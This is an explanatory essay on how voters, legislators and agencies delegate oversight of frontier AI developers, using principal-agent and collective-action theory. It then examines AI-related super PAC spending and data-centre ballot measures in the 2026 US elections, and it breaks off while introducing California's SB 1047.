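# The Public, Legislators and Regulators: How Oversight of AI Developers Is Delegated

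## How the public delegates oversight, and why each step can fail

Democracies regulate technical industries by delegation: citizens hand the task to the people they elect, who hand most of it on to specialists. Oversight of artificial intelligence follows this pattern. Few of the people who want checks on powerful AI systems could inspect a model, interpret its test results or draft a technical standard. They vote for legislators, and the legislators pass laws and fund an agency. The agency writes requirements or tests models, and for much of what it knows it depends on the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Written out, the sequence is short:

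voters → legislators → agency → frontier developer

Economists call whoever hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. When each agent is also the principal of the next, political scientists call the series a chain of delegation. A legislator, for example, is the voters' agent and the regulatory agency's principal. The gap between what a principal wanted and what the agent delivered is called agency loss, a term that isn't specific to government agencies.

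Real constitutions are less tidy than the diagram. American voters elect both a president and a Congress, and the president picks the people who run most agencies, so an agency answers to two sets of politicians. Parliamentary systems come closer to a single chain of delegation. *Political parties in parliamentary democracies* (Müller, 2000) describes parties as the central mechanism that makes delegation and accountability work in Western Europe. The last link, between agency and developer, also differs from the others. Voters choose legislators and legislatures create agencies, but no official chose the developer, whose managers answer to investors. An agency can treat the company as its agent only as far as the law or the company's goodwill allows.

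### Principals, agents and monitors

A government may want every developer to check, before release, whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer's staff know what their tests found and officials do not, which economists call hidden information. The developer also decides how hard its staff look, and an official who reads a clean report cannot tell whether the search was thorough. Economists call this hidden action. These problems matter mainly because the developer and the government want different things. The developer earns revenue from an early release, while people outside it would bear most of any harm the release causes.

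Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models a bureau that carries out a project for legislators at a cost D = θ − ξ, where θ is what the project would cost if the bureau made no effort to economise and ξ is what it saves through effort. Only the bureau knows θ. The legislators see D but cannot work out θ or ξ from it. In an invented example, a bill of $100 million could come from a $100 million project on which the bureau made no effort, or from a $130 million project on which it saved $30 million through effort.

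A principal's remedies are to pick an agent whose aims resemble its own, tie rewards to results, inspect the work, or dismiss the agent. All of these take money or attention. Inspection also takes expertise that the principal often lacks, so the principal delegates the inspection too.

A legislature that sets up an agency to watch developers takes on a second principal-agent problem, because it must now judge whether the agency is watching. The agency's effort is as hard to see as the developer's, since a lax inspector and a diligent one who found nothing file the same report. The agency's aims can also drift, because its staff may hope for jobs in the industry or want to stay on good terms with a company that gives them access voluntarily. The agency and the company can even come to share an interest against the principal, since a reassuring report helps the company avoid a delay and the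 agency avoid a dispute. The extreme form is regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts shift a rule or an agency away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A monitor therefore reduces the loss only if the principal can hold the monitor to account more easily than it could hold the original agent to account.

Administrative law, the body of rules that governs agencies, developed around this difficulty. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that agencies know more about their field than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. Capture or internal pressure may also divert agencies from their purpose. American courts respond by checking procedure where they cannot judge substance. They require an agency to consider the whole record of evidence, give its true reasons rather than justifications made up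 afterwards, and let affected people comment on a proposed rule. A judge with no technical training can enforce those duties. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further and ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of the statutes that empower them. Procedural checks work better on an agency that ignored evidence in its files than on one that never collected it.

### Olson's argument about large groups

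The first link depends on voters telling legislators what they want and noticing whether they get it. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect little of either. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, contrary to what many social scientists of his time assumed. Everyone in a large group gains if the group succeeds, including the members who did nothing, and no ordinary member's effort noticeably changes the outcome. A rational member therefore leaves the effort to others, even when the whole group agrees about the goal and how to reach it. This is the collective-action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the standard example of air pollution. Each person breathes the cleaner air whether or not he stops polluting, so governments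 pass laws to make people pollute less.

Suppose, for illustration, that better oversight of AI developers is worth $40 a year to each of 260 million adults, or $10.4 billion a year in total. If one citizen can raise the odds of getting it by one in a million by writing letters and going to meetings, that citizen can expect to gain $0.00004 a year. A firm that would lose $1 billion under the new rules and can shift the odds by 5 percentage points can expect to gain $50 million from lobbying, so it would rationally spend up to that amount.

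The public has ten times as much at stake as the firm. A campaign that moved the odds by the same 5 points in the public's favour would be worth $520 million to the public, or $2 to each adult. But nobody has a reason to contribute $2, because the campaign will succeed or fail regardless of any one contribution. A diffuse public is a large group of people like this, who each have a small stake and little means of acting together.

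A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* that the average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

Small groups avoid much of this problem. If five equal firms share the $1 billion stake, each expects $10 million from the same 5-point shift, so any one of them would pay for an $8 million campaign alone, even though the other four would benefit without contributing. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) lists two conditions that can make collective action possible, small numbers and selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to those who contribute. Olson found selective incentives behind most of the big American lobbies of his day. The American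 Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and its help against malpractice suits, unions relied on compulsory membership, and farm organisations sold insurance. Their political power was a by-product of these activities.

Business rarely needed such devices, because most industries contain few firms. Olson cites an index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A single large company with a private stake in a rule is what Olson calls a "group of one", and has no collective-action problem.

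But diffuse groups often do organise. Within five years of the book's publication, Americans had founded the Environmental Defense Fund (1967) and Common Cause (1970), which lobby for things their members share with everybody else. Olson had already allowed for some exceptions. He thought his theory was of little use for explaining philanthropic and religious lobbies, or people who keep working for lost causes. He added in a footnote that a person who expects an incalculably large benefit may rationally contribute to a mass movement, because even a tiny share of that benefit can be worth more than the contribution. Anyone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe sees stakes of that kind. A rich donor who cares enough is also in the same position as the single large firm, and such donors paid for campaigns over AI policy in the 2026 US elections.

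Olson's argument is weaker when applied to altruists. He held that an unselfish member of a large group would not contribute either, because the effect would be imperceptible, and he compared such a person to a man holding back a flood with a pail. But a citizen who counts the benefit to all 260 million adults, and who has the invented one-in-a-million influence, produces an expected $10,400 of value. With the average 2008 voter's odds, the figure is still about $173. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), published by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives a more general proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, then in any election that is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The total benefit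 grows with the population while that chance shrinks in step, so voting is worthwhile for an altruist roughly when the better candidate is worth more to the average citizen than the trouble of voting. The free-rider result therefore requires people to be considerably more selfish than Olson thought, although an altruist can still back the wrong candidate, and a vote settles many issues at once.

He explained separately that people vote at all because voting takes too little effort for most of them to notice. He quoted Dr Johnson, who said the English would restore their exiled Stuart kings if a mere vote could do it, but "would not give twenty shillings to bring it about". Voting is thus the only way a diffuse public participates in large numbers. Parties make use of it, and Müller says one reason parties exist is that they help overcome the dilemma of collective action.

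### When concentrated interests win

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or spread over many, and used this to predict the kind of political conflict each would provoke. A subsidy or a shield from competition gives a lot to a few and costs everybody else a little, so the beneficiaries lobby and the payers hardly notice. Wilson called this client politics. Labour law sets one organised group against another, which he called interest-group politics. A programme such as Social Security spreads both its costs and its benefits widely, and general opinion tends to decide the outcome, which he called majoritarian politics.

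Safety rules for AI developers mostly have spread-out benefits and concentrated costs. By Olson's logic, such rules should almost never pass. Wilson observed that rules of this kind sometimes do, as the American car-safety and clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s did, and he called the process entrepreneurial politics. It depends on a skilled advocate who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse people who would not have organised on their own. These laws are vulnerable after they pass, because the public turns to other things while the regulated firms keep dealing with the agency every week.

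Wilson's categories are hard to apply because people disagree about who bears a cost. A developer can describe a testing requirement as a threat to the whole country's competitiveness, and if voters believe it, they will see a cost that falls on a few firms as their own. Large developers may also welcome a requirement that smaller rivals cannot meet, so the same rule can burden some firms and benefit others. The categories depend on how people currently see a policy, and lobbyists try to change that.

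An advocate's influence depends on salience, the amount of attention voters pay to an issue at a given time. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate corporate control, meaning who may buy and sell companies. Few voters follow that subject, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes their influence to superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and little of it to campaign donations. He concludes in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

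Mark Smith's work on the US Chamber of Commerce supports the same conclusion. American Affairs reports that, across more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position, it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite business are often the ones voters care about, which gives politicians a reason to resist. Olson had expected something similar for a different reason. He thought that single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole is a large group with a free-rider problem, and that it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare.

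The main dispute over Culpepper's finding is about where salience comes from. In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), Glenn Morgan and Christian Lyhne Ibsen argue that salience is socially constructed rather than a fixed property of a policy area. If so, companies can work to keep public attention off an issue, and the theory explains less because they partly control the salience that is meant to explain their influence. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper grants that context matters but replies that voters in most places care about some subjects, such as immigration and income tax.

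Culpepper also revises the original account in three ways. First, companies have learned to fight in public. In Switzerland, united business associations persuaded many voters that a proposed inheritance tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and opinion swung against it. Second, individual companies, especially the technology giants, have overtaken associations in political influence. Third, public attention constrains business only if voters see roughly the same news, which is less true than it was. The growing influence of individual companies may matter most for AI policy, since the leading developers are few and rich enough to lobby alone.

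### Two ways to watch an agency

Legislators, in turn, have many agencies to monitor and little time for any of them. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's 1984 article "Congressional Oversight Overlooked", as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, which is direct and expensive, Congress inspects agencies on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, helps them organise, and acts when they complain.

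McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms served legislators better than inspections, because citizens do much of the work and Congress spends its time on cases that someone cares about. So a Congress that seldom holds inspections may still be doing its job. Journalists can sound the alarm too. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) opens with a July 2019 ProPublica report on a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A routine inspection probably would not have found the group.

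Fire alarms depend on complaints, and Olson's argument implies that organised groups will complain more than the diffuse public, because complaining takes effort. An agency will therefore draw complaints sooner if it burdens an industry than if it is too lenient. People also have to see a harm before they can report it. A patient can report a bad reaction to a drug, but nobody outside an AI company can report a dangerous capability that testers failed to look for. For risks that become visible only when they cause damage, there is little substitute for patrols.

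Scholars disagree about how well either method works in practice. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a split between those who think expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and those who think oversight is enough to prevent this. Elaine Kamarck finds that Congress still answers alarms but has become less willing to patrol, according to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* Selin counts a wider set of actions and concludes that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Both findings can be true, because Selin treats oversight partly as a symbol and a signal, and a count of such actions doesn't measure how much legislators learned from them.

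### Several principals, one agent

An agency usually has more than one overseer. In the United States, it may answer to committees in both chambers of Congress, the committees that control its money, and the White House. When they want different things, the agency has more freedom to do as it likes. Suppose, on an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10, that the House wants a rule set at 3 and the Senate wants 7. An agency that prefers 6 can choose 6, because both chambers must agree on a replacement to overrule it by statute. The Senate would reject any lower number, and the House would reject any higher one. The same is true of any other rule between 3 and 7. For an AI testing body, the conflict may be between finding hazards and helping domestic companies compete, and a body told to do both can cite whichever instruction suits it.

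Gailmard showed that oversight can fail even when the principals agree. The model has two legislative principals who both value the bureau's project. Each can pay a cost C for an audit that has a probability π of revealing the bureau's true efficiency, and both principals learn the result. If that knowledge is worth G to each of them, one audit is worth πG to each principal and 2πG to the pair. When C lies between those two amounts, an audit would benefit them jointly, but neither will pay for it. For example, if G is $10 million, π is one half and C is $6 million, the pair forgoes an expected benefit of $10 million to save $6 million.

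Better audit tools can make discovery less likely. A second audit adds only π(1 − π)G for each principal, because the first may already have succeeded. In this example, G is still $10 million and C is $2.4 million. If an audit works 55% of the time, the second is worth about $2.5 million to the principal who buys it, so both principals audit and the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%. If better tools raise an audit's success rate to 62%, the second is worth slightly less than it costs, so one principal drops out and the chance of discovery falls to 62%. The pair's net gain also falls, from about $11.2 million to $10 million.

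These results hold when the principals care only about the information. Gailmard also allows for private rewards, such as the headlines a committee chair earns from exposing waste, which can make an audit worthwhile for a single principal. For some costs, the model yields exactly the right amount of oversight. Having several principals also helps in practice, because an industry that wins over one committee must still deal with the others.

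### How losses compound

Losses at successive links multiply. If we treat the developer's management and engineers separately, there are four links: voters to legislators, legislators to the agency, the agency to the company's management, and management to the engineers who do the work. If each link passes on 80% of the public's aim, no single link looks bad, but the engineers carry out only 41% of that aim (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For them to carry out 80%, every link would have to pass on about 95%. One weak link can greatly reduce the total. If three links pass on 80% and the fourth passes on 30%, the engineers carry out only 15%.

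Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in this way in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, where they treated each approval that a programme needs as independent of the others. The product of many such probabilities is tiny, which makes it a paradox that any federal programme succeeds, as Alexander recounts in *Improbable Implementation* (online 2008). One answer, which Alexander credits to Bowen, is to drop the assumption of independence. Trying again after a refusal also helps. If a proposal has an 80% chance at each of four approvals, and its backers can try twice at each, the chance at each rises to 96% and the chance of clearing all four rises from 41% to 85%.

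The 41% figure rests on the same assumption of independence, that each link loses a fresh fifth of whatever reaches it. If the industry objects to one provision and defeats it in the legislature, the agency cannot lose it again, and the public may still receive close to 80%. Dependence can also increase the total loss. A vague statute makes an agency timid, and a timid agency makes developers careless, so an early loss enlarges the later ones. Parties create both kinds of dependence, because the same party may control the legislature and appoint the head of the agency.

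The sum also leaves out routes from the public to the developer that lie outside the chain. A citizen with standing can sue an agency or a company, a newspaper can print what a regulator missed, and voters can remove a government whose agencies failed them. Each of these routes skips several links and can recover some of the oversight lost there, but they also depend on information. If only the developer knows its test results and no law requires it to publish them, a plaintiff or reporter has little to go on unless an employee discloses them.

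## The 2026 US elections and the money spent on AI policy

If Olson is right, many Americans should want AI developers regulated but most should do little about it, while the firms that would bear the cost of regulation should spend money on politics. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offer a test of both predictions. Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules. On election day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres.

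### What voters want, and how much it matters to them

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats (77%), Republicans (53%) and independents held this view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts that share at 63%, with 2% saying it is advancing too slowly. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

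*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. Worry about work may be behind the rise, since a CBS News poll in May found that most Americans, young and old, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Support for regulation was broad but its salience was low, and Culpepper expects organised business to get its way in that situation.

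Many voters also doubt that the later steps of delegation would work. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports Pew's finding that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubt that companies will use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. If 65% of Americans want more regulation and 67% doubt the government can do it well, at least about a third must hold both opinions. These people have little reason to choose a candidate for promising an AI law.

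### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First formed in response a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Each group has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans, so that it can spend in both parties' primaries. Each also has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

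Published totals vary with the date and with the committees that a reporter includes. The spending figures in the table come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from campaign filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The two pages are *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, both from White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The *Leading the Future* page counts spending into October. The *Public First* page is older and leaves out, for example, $600,000 that Public First spent against Gabe Evans, a Colorado congressman, so its totals are minimums.

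| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, none of it for elections; Anthropic staff, over $3 million |
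| Spent on candidates | $37.3 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in at least 14 races |
| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC report reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office. The committees' filings add up to $80.8 million. The $125 million may include pledges or gifts to the nonprofit, which the public cannot check.

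The network copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC group that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the donors' preferred rules, and giving money to actual or potential allies in both parties. The method saves money because one expensive defeat can also frighten hundreds of legislators whose races the network never enters.

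Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and journalists assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that the company had forbidden that use. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on the same terms, for public education and policy work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately given $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

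Anthropic's employees paid for some of the ads. Much of the rest of the money came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The original donors of that money are not public.

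Anthropic's restricted money probably still helped the election effort. Tax rules stop a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its primary activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. Each dollar Public First Action spends on education therefore lets it spend up to about a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

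New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, votes so heavily Democratic that the party's primary in effect decides who wins the seat. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, ran there after co-writing the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop him in retaliation for his work on the law.

Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million in his favour. The total of $21.4 million is close to the $21.3 million that Sledge calculated from FEC records. News reports give other figures because some stop at an earlier date and some include more groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, compiled when AI super PACs had spent only $9.67 million on the race, lists two more committees on Bores's side: You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire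 Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, which it says received $790,000 from Anthropic employees. Including such groups, Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts the spending for Bores at more than $18 million and Rogelberg puts it at $19 million, so his side had more than twice as much AI money as his opponents.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, on 23 June. Lasher won 39% of the vote and Bores about 35% in a field of five.

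Lasher's win was not a defeat for regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out. Bores did not support a halt. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House whom OpenAI had just hired, wrote that it would not be "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

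The result also shows little about the influence of money. Lasher was the favourite before the AI groups got involved. He had the endorsement of the retiring member, Jerry Nadler, and of the governor, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to promote him. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate his win. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing supporters of a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

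Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, says the attack ads helped Bores. According to Calvin, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued similarly on the eve of the vote that the crypto industry's political strategy does not work for AI. Culpepper's theory offers a reason, since few voters have any opinion about crypto rules and an attack over such an obscure subject carries little risk. But Bores's rise also coincided with $18 million of advertising in his favour. The attacks may have won him voters directly or mainly attracted donors, and one race is not enough to tell which.

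Politico's source inside Leading the Future's circle did not expect another campaign of that kind. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" that had shown how much money his side could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

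### Results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total excludes state races, which had received more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, according to an August report in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

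Many accounts of the results add AI money to crypto money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts the total at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. The combined record in close races looks very bad, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side in the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Most of that came from crypto, which spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, but he won.

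The AI groups Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, and 42% of it went to the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

White's tracker treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party (White, *Election results*). The next table lists the AI money, excluding crypto spending, in the close or unexpectedly close races that White covered on 4 November in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The South Carolina figure comes from the tracker's page on Leading the Future. Totals for that race range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on how late they were made.

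| Race | AI money | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
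| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Won |
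| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |

About $8.7 million of the spending in this list backed the losing side and about $2.5 million the winning side. Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two of three. Four other contests were still too close to call that morning.

The results in the table were not a vote on AI policy. Every candidate who lost with AI money behind them was a Republican, on a night when Democrats took Senate seats in South Carolina, Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Texas. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans supported by either AI camp in the closest races lost. A national swing against Republicans is enough to explain those losses. AI policy came up in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline", but no published figure shows how many votes the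 issue changed.

The candidates whom the AI groups supported in safe seats won, but they would have won without that support. Win rates are therefore nearly useless as a measure of influence. The clearest example is the crypto network Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

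Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In July, Leading the Future had described its aim as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a friendly incumbent in a safe seat is a success whether or not the money changed the vote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has a little over $20 million.

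### The data-centre ballot measures

Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters sided against the industry in 40 of the 41 local measures. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, that banned data centres outright, and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory, so officials there may still decide otherwise.

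Voters told reporters about water and electricity demand, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the land that data centres take up. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions a wish for local control. These burdens fall on people near the site, who can observe them, while the benefits of the AI systems inside go to users everywhere. In Wilson's terms, the costs of a data centre are concentrated on its neighbours, which gives them reason to organise.

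Suppose that a planned data centre would take $30,000 off the value of a neighbouring house, and that the owner could raise the chance of a ban by 2 percentage points by knocking on doors. Canvassing would then be worth $600 to the owner. The citizen in the earlier example who wrote letters in favour of national AI oversight could expect to gain $0.00004 a year. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so large that the homeowner would still have far more to gain under other plausible numbers.

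Two more features of the measures helped. A ballot measure covers one issue, whereas a candidate takes positions on many, so a voter who cares moderately about data centres can act on that view without giving up anything else. A binding measure also makes the rule directly, which avoids the losses that delegation to legislators and an agency usually causes.

Local costs don't explain all of the opposition to data centres. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new ones, and far fewer can live close to one. In Texas, the dispute reached state politics through the sales tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the exemption at a projected $3.3 billion, based on research by Good Jobs First. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end it.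 Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural counties had linked the tax break to school closures. Whether people can see a cost seems to matter more than how close they live to a data centre, and linking the exemption to school closures makes its cost easier to see.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes part of the result to Black environmental groups that had fought such projects for years. These groups filled the role that Wilson assigned to policy entrepreneurs. The 41 places were not a random sample of American towns, because measures generally reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. The industry might have done better in towns that never held a vote.

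### Whether the public acted together

The ballot measures are the best evidence that the public can overcome its collective-action problem, but they concern land and electricity. A town that bans a data centre affects where a company builds, not how it tests its models. The evidence about oversight is weaker. Politicians who favour AI rules did well in several places. Lasher won, and so did Doug Fiefia, a Republican elected to the Utah state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Neither contest offered voters a clear choice for or against regulation. These races show that candidates could support AI rules and still win, but not that voters rewarded them for it.

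People were also far more willing to vote than to donate. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers support, reported having nearly $400,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Olson would have expected both the turnout and the gap in funding.

The spending may have influenced legislators in ways that election results cannot show, for example if one dropped a bill after seeing $8 million spent against a colleague. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians", and Bores warned, according to Newsday, that the spending would deter state and federal lawmakers from trying to rein in the industry. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told NPR that such spending shapes "who is at the table" when legislators write new laws (WYSU, 2026).

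Calvin thinks Leading the Future entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians don't much fear. He has an interest in saying so, but the group later moved most of its autumn spending to safe seats, which a group confident in its threat would be unlikely to do. Outside events may also have weakened the threat. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the White House took more interest in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI began to support stronger state rules and mandatory federal reviews. Carson credits pressure from Public First for OpenAI's growing distance from Leading the Future, but he offers no way to separate the effect of that pressure from the company's other reasons. A proper test of whether the threat has weakened would compare the AI bills that legislators, especially those facing a primary, introduced or sponsored before and after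 the New York campaign. The election returns don't contain that information.

The pro-regulation side's funding is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that the public organised itself. By the tracker's count, six contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $3.15 million, made up nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million that the lead Public First super PAC had raised. Olson's footnote about people who expect an incalculably large benefit may describe some of these donors, who work on the technology and may take its dangers more seriously than most people do. Their employer also has a commercial interest in the rules. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic wants policies that would benefit its business. Rules that smaller rivals cannot meet might do that. Either motive would lead to the same donations, so it is impossible to tell from the donations which one is at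 work.

A diffuse public is better off with a rich ally than without one, and in New York the ally outspent the other side. But whoever pays for a campaign has a say in which policies it supports. In its July statement, Anthropic called for measures including mandatory testing of dangerous models, independent evaluation, civil penalties and tighter controls on chip exports. It did not call for limits on data centres, the one AI-related policy that voters themselves put into law in November.

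## State laws in California and New York

New York's RAISE Act, which made Alex Bores a target for Leading the Future, was the second American state law on the safety of frontier models. The first was California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Legislators in both states passed bills that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both governors insisted instead on a law that mostly requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

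### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The early versions centred on a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes this as a developer's reasonable belief that a model neither has nor comes close to having a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and later changes to the model. The bill would also have created a state body to oversee these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

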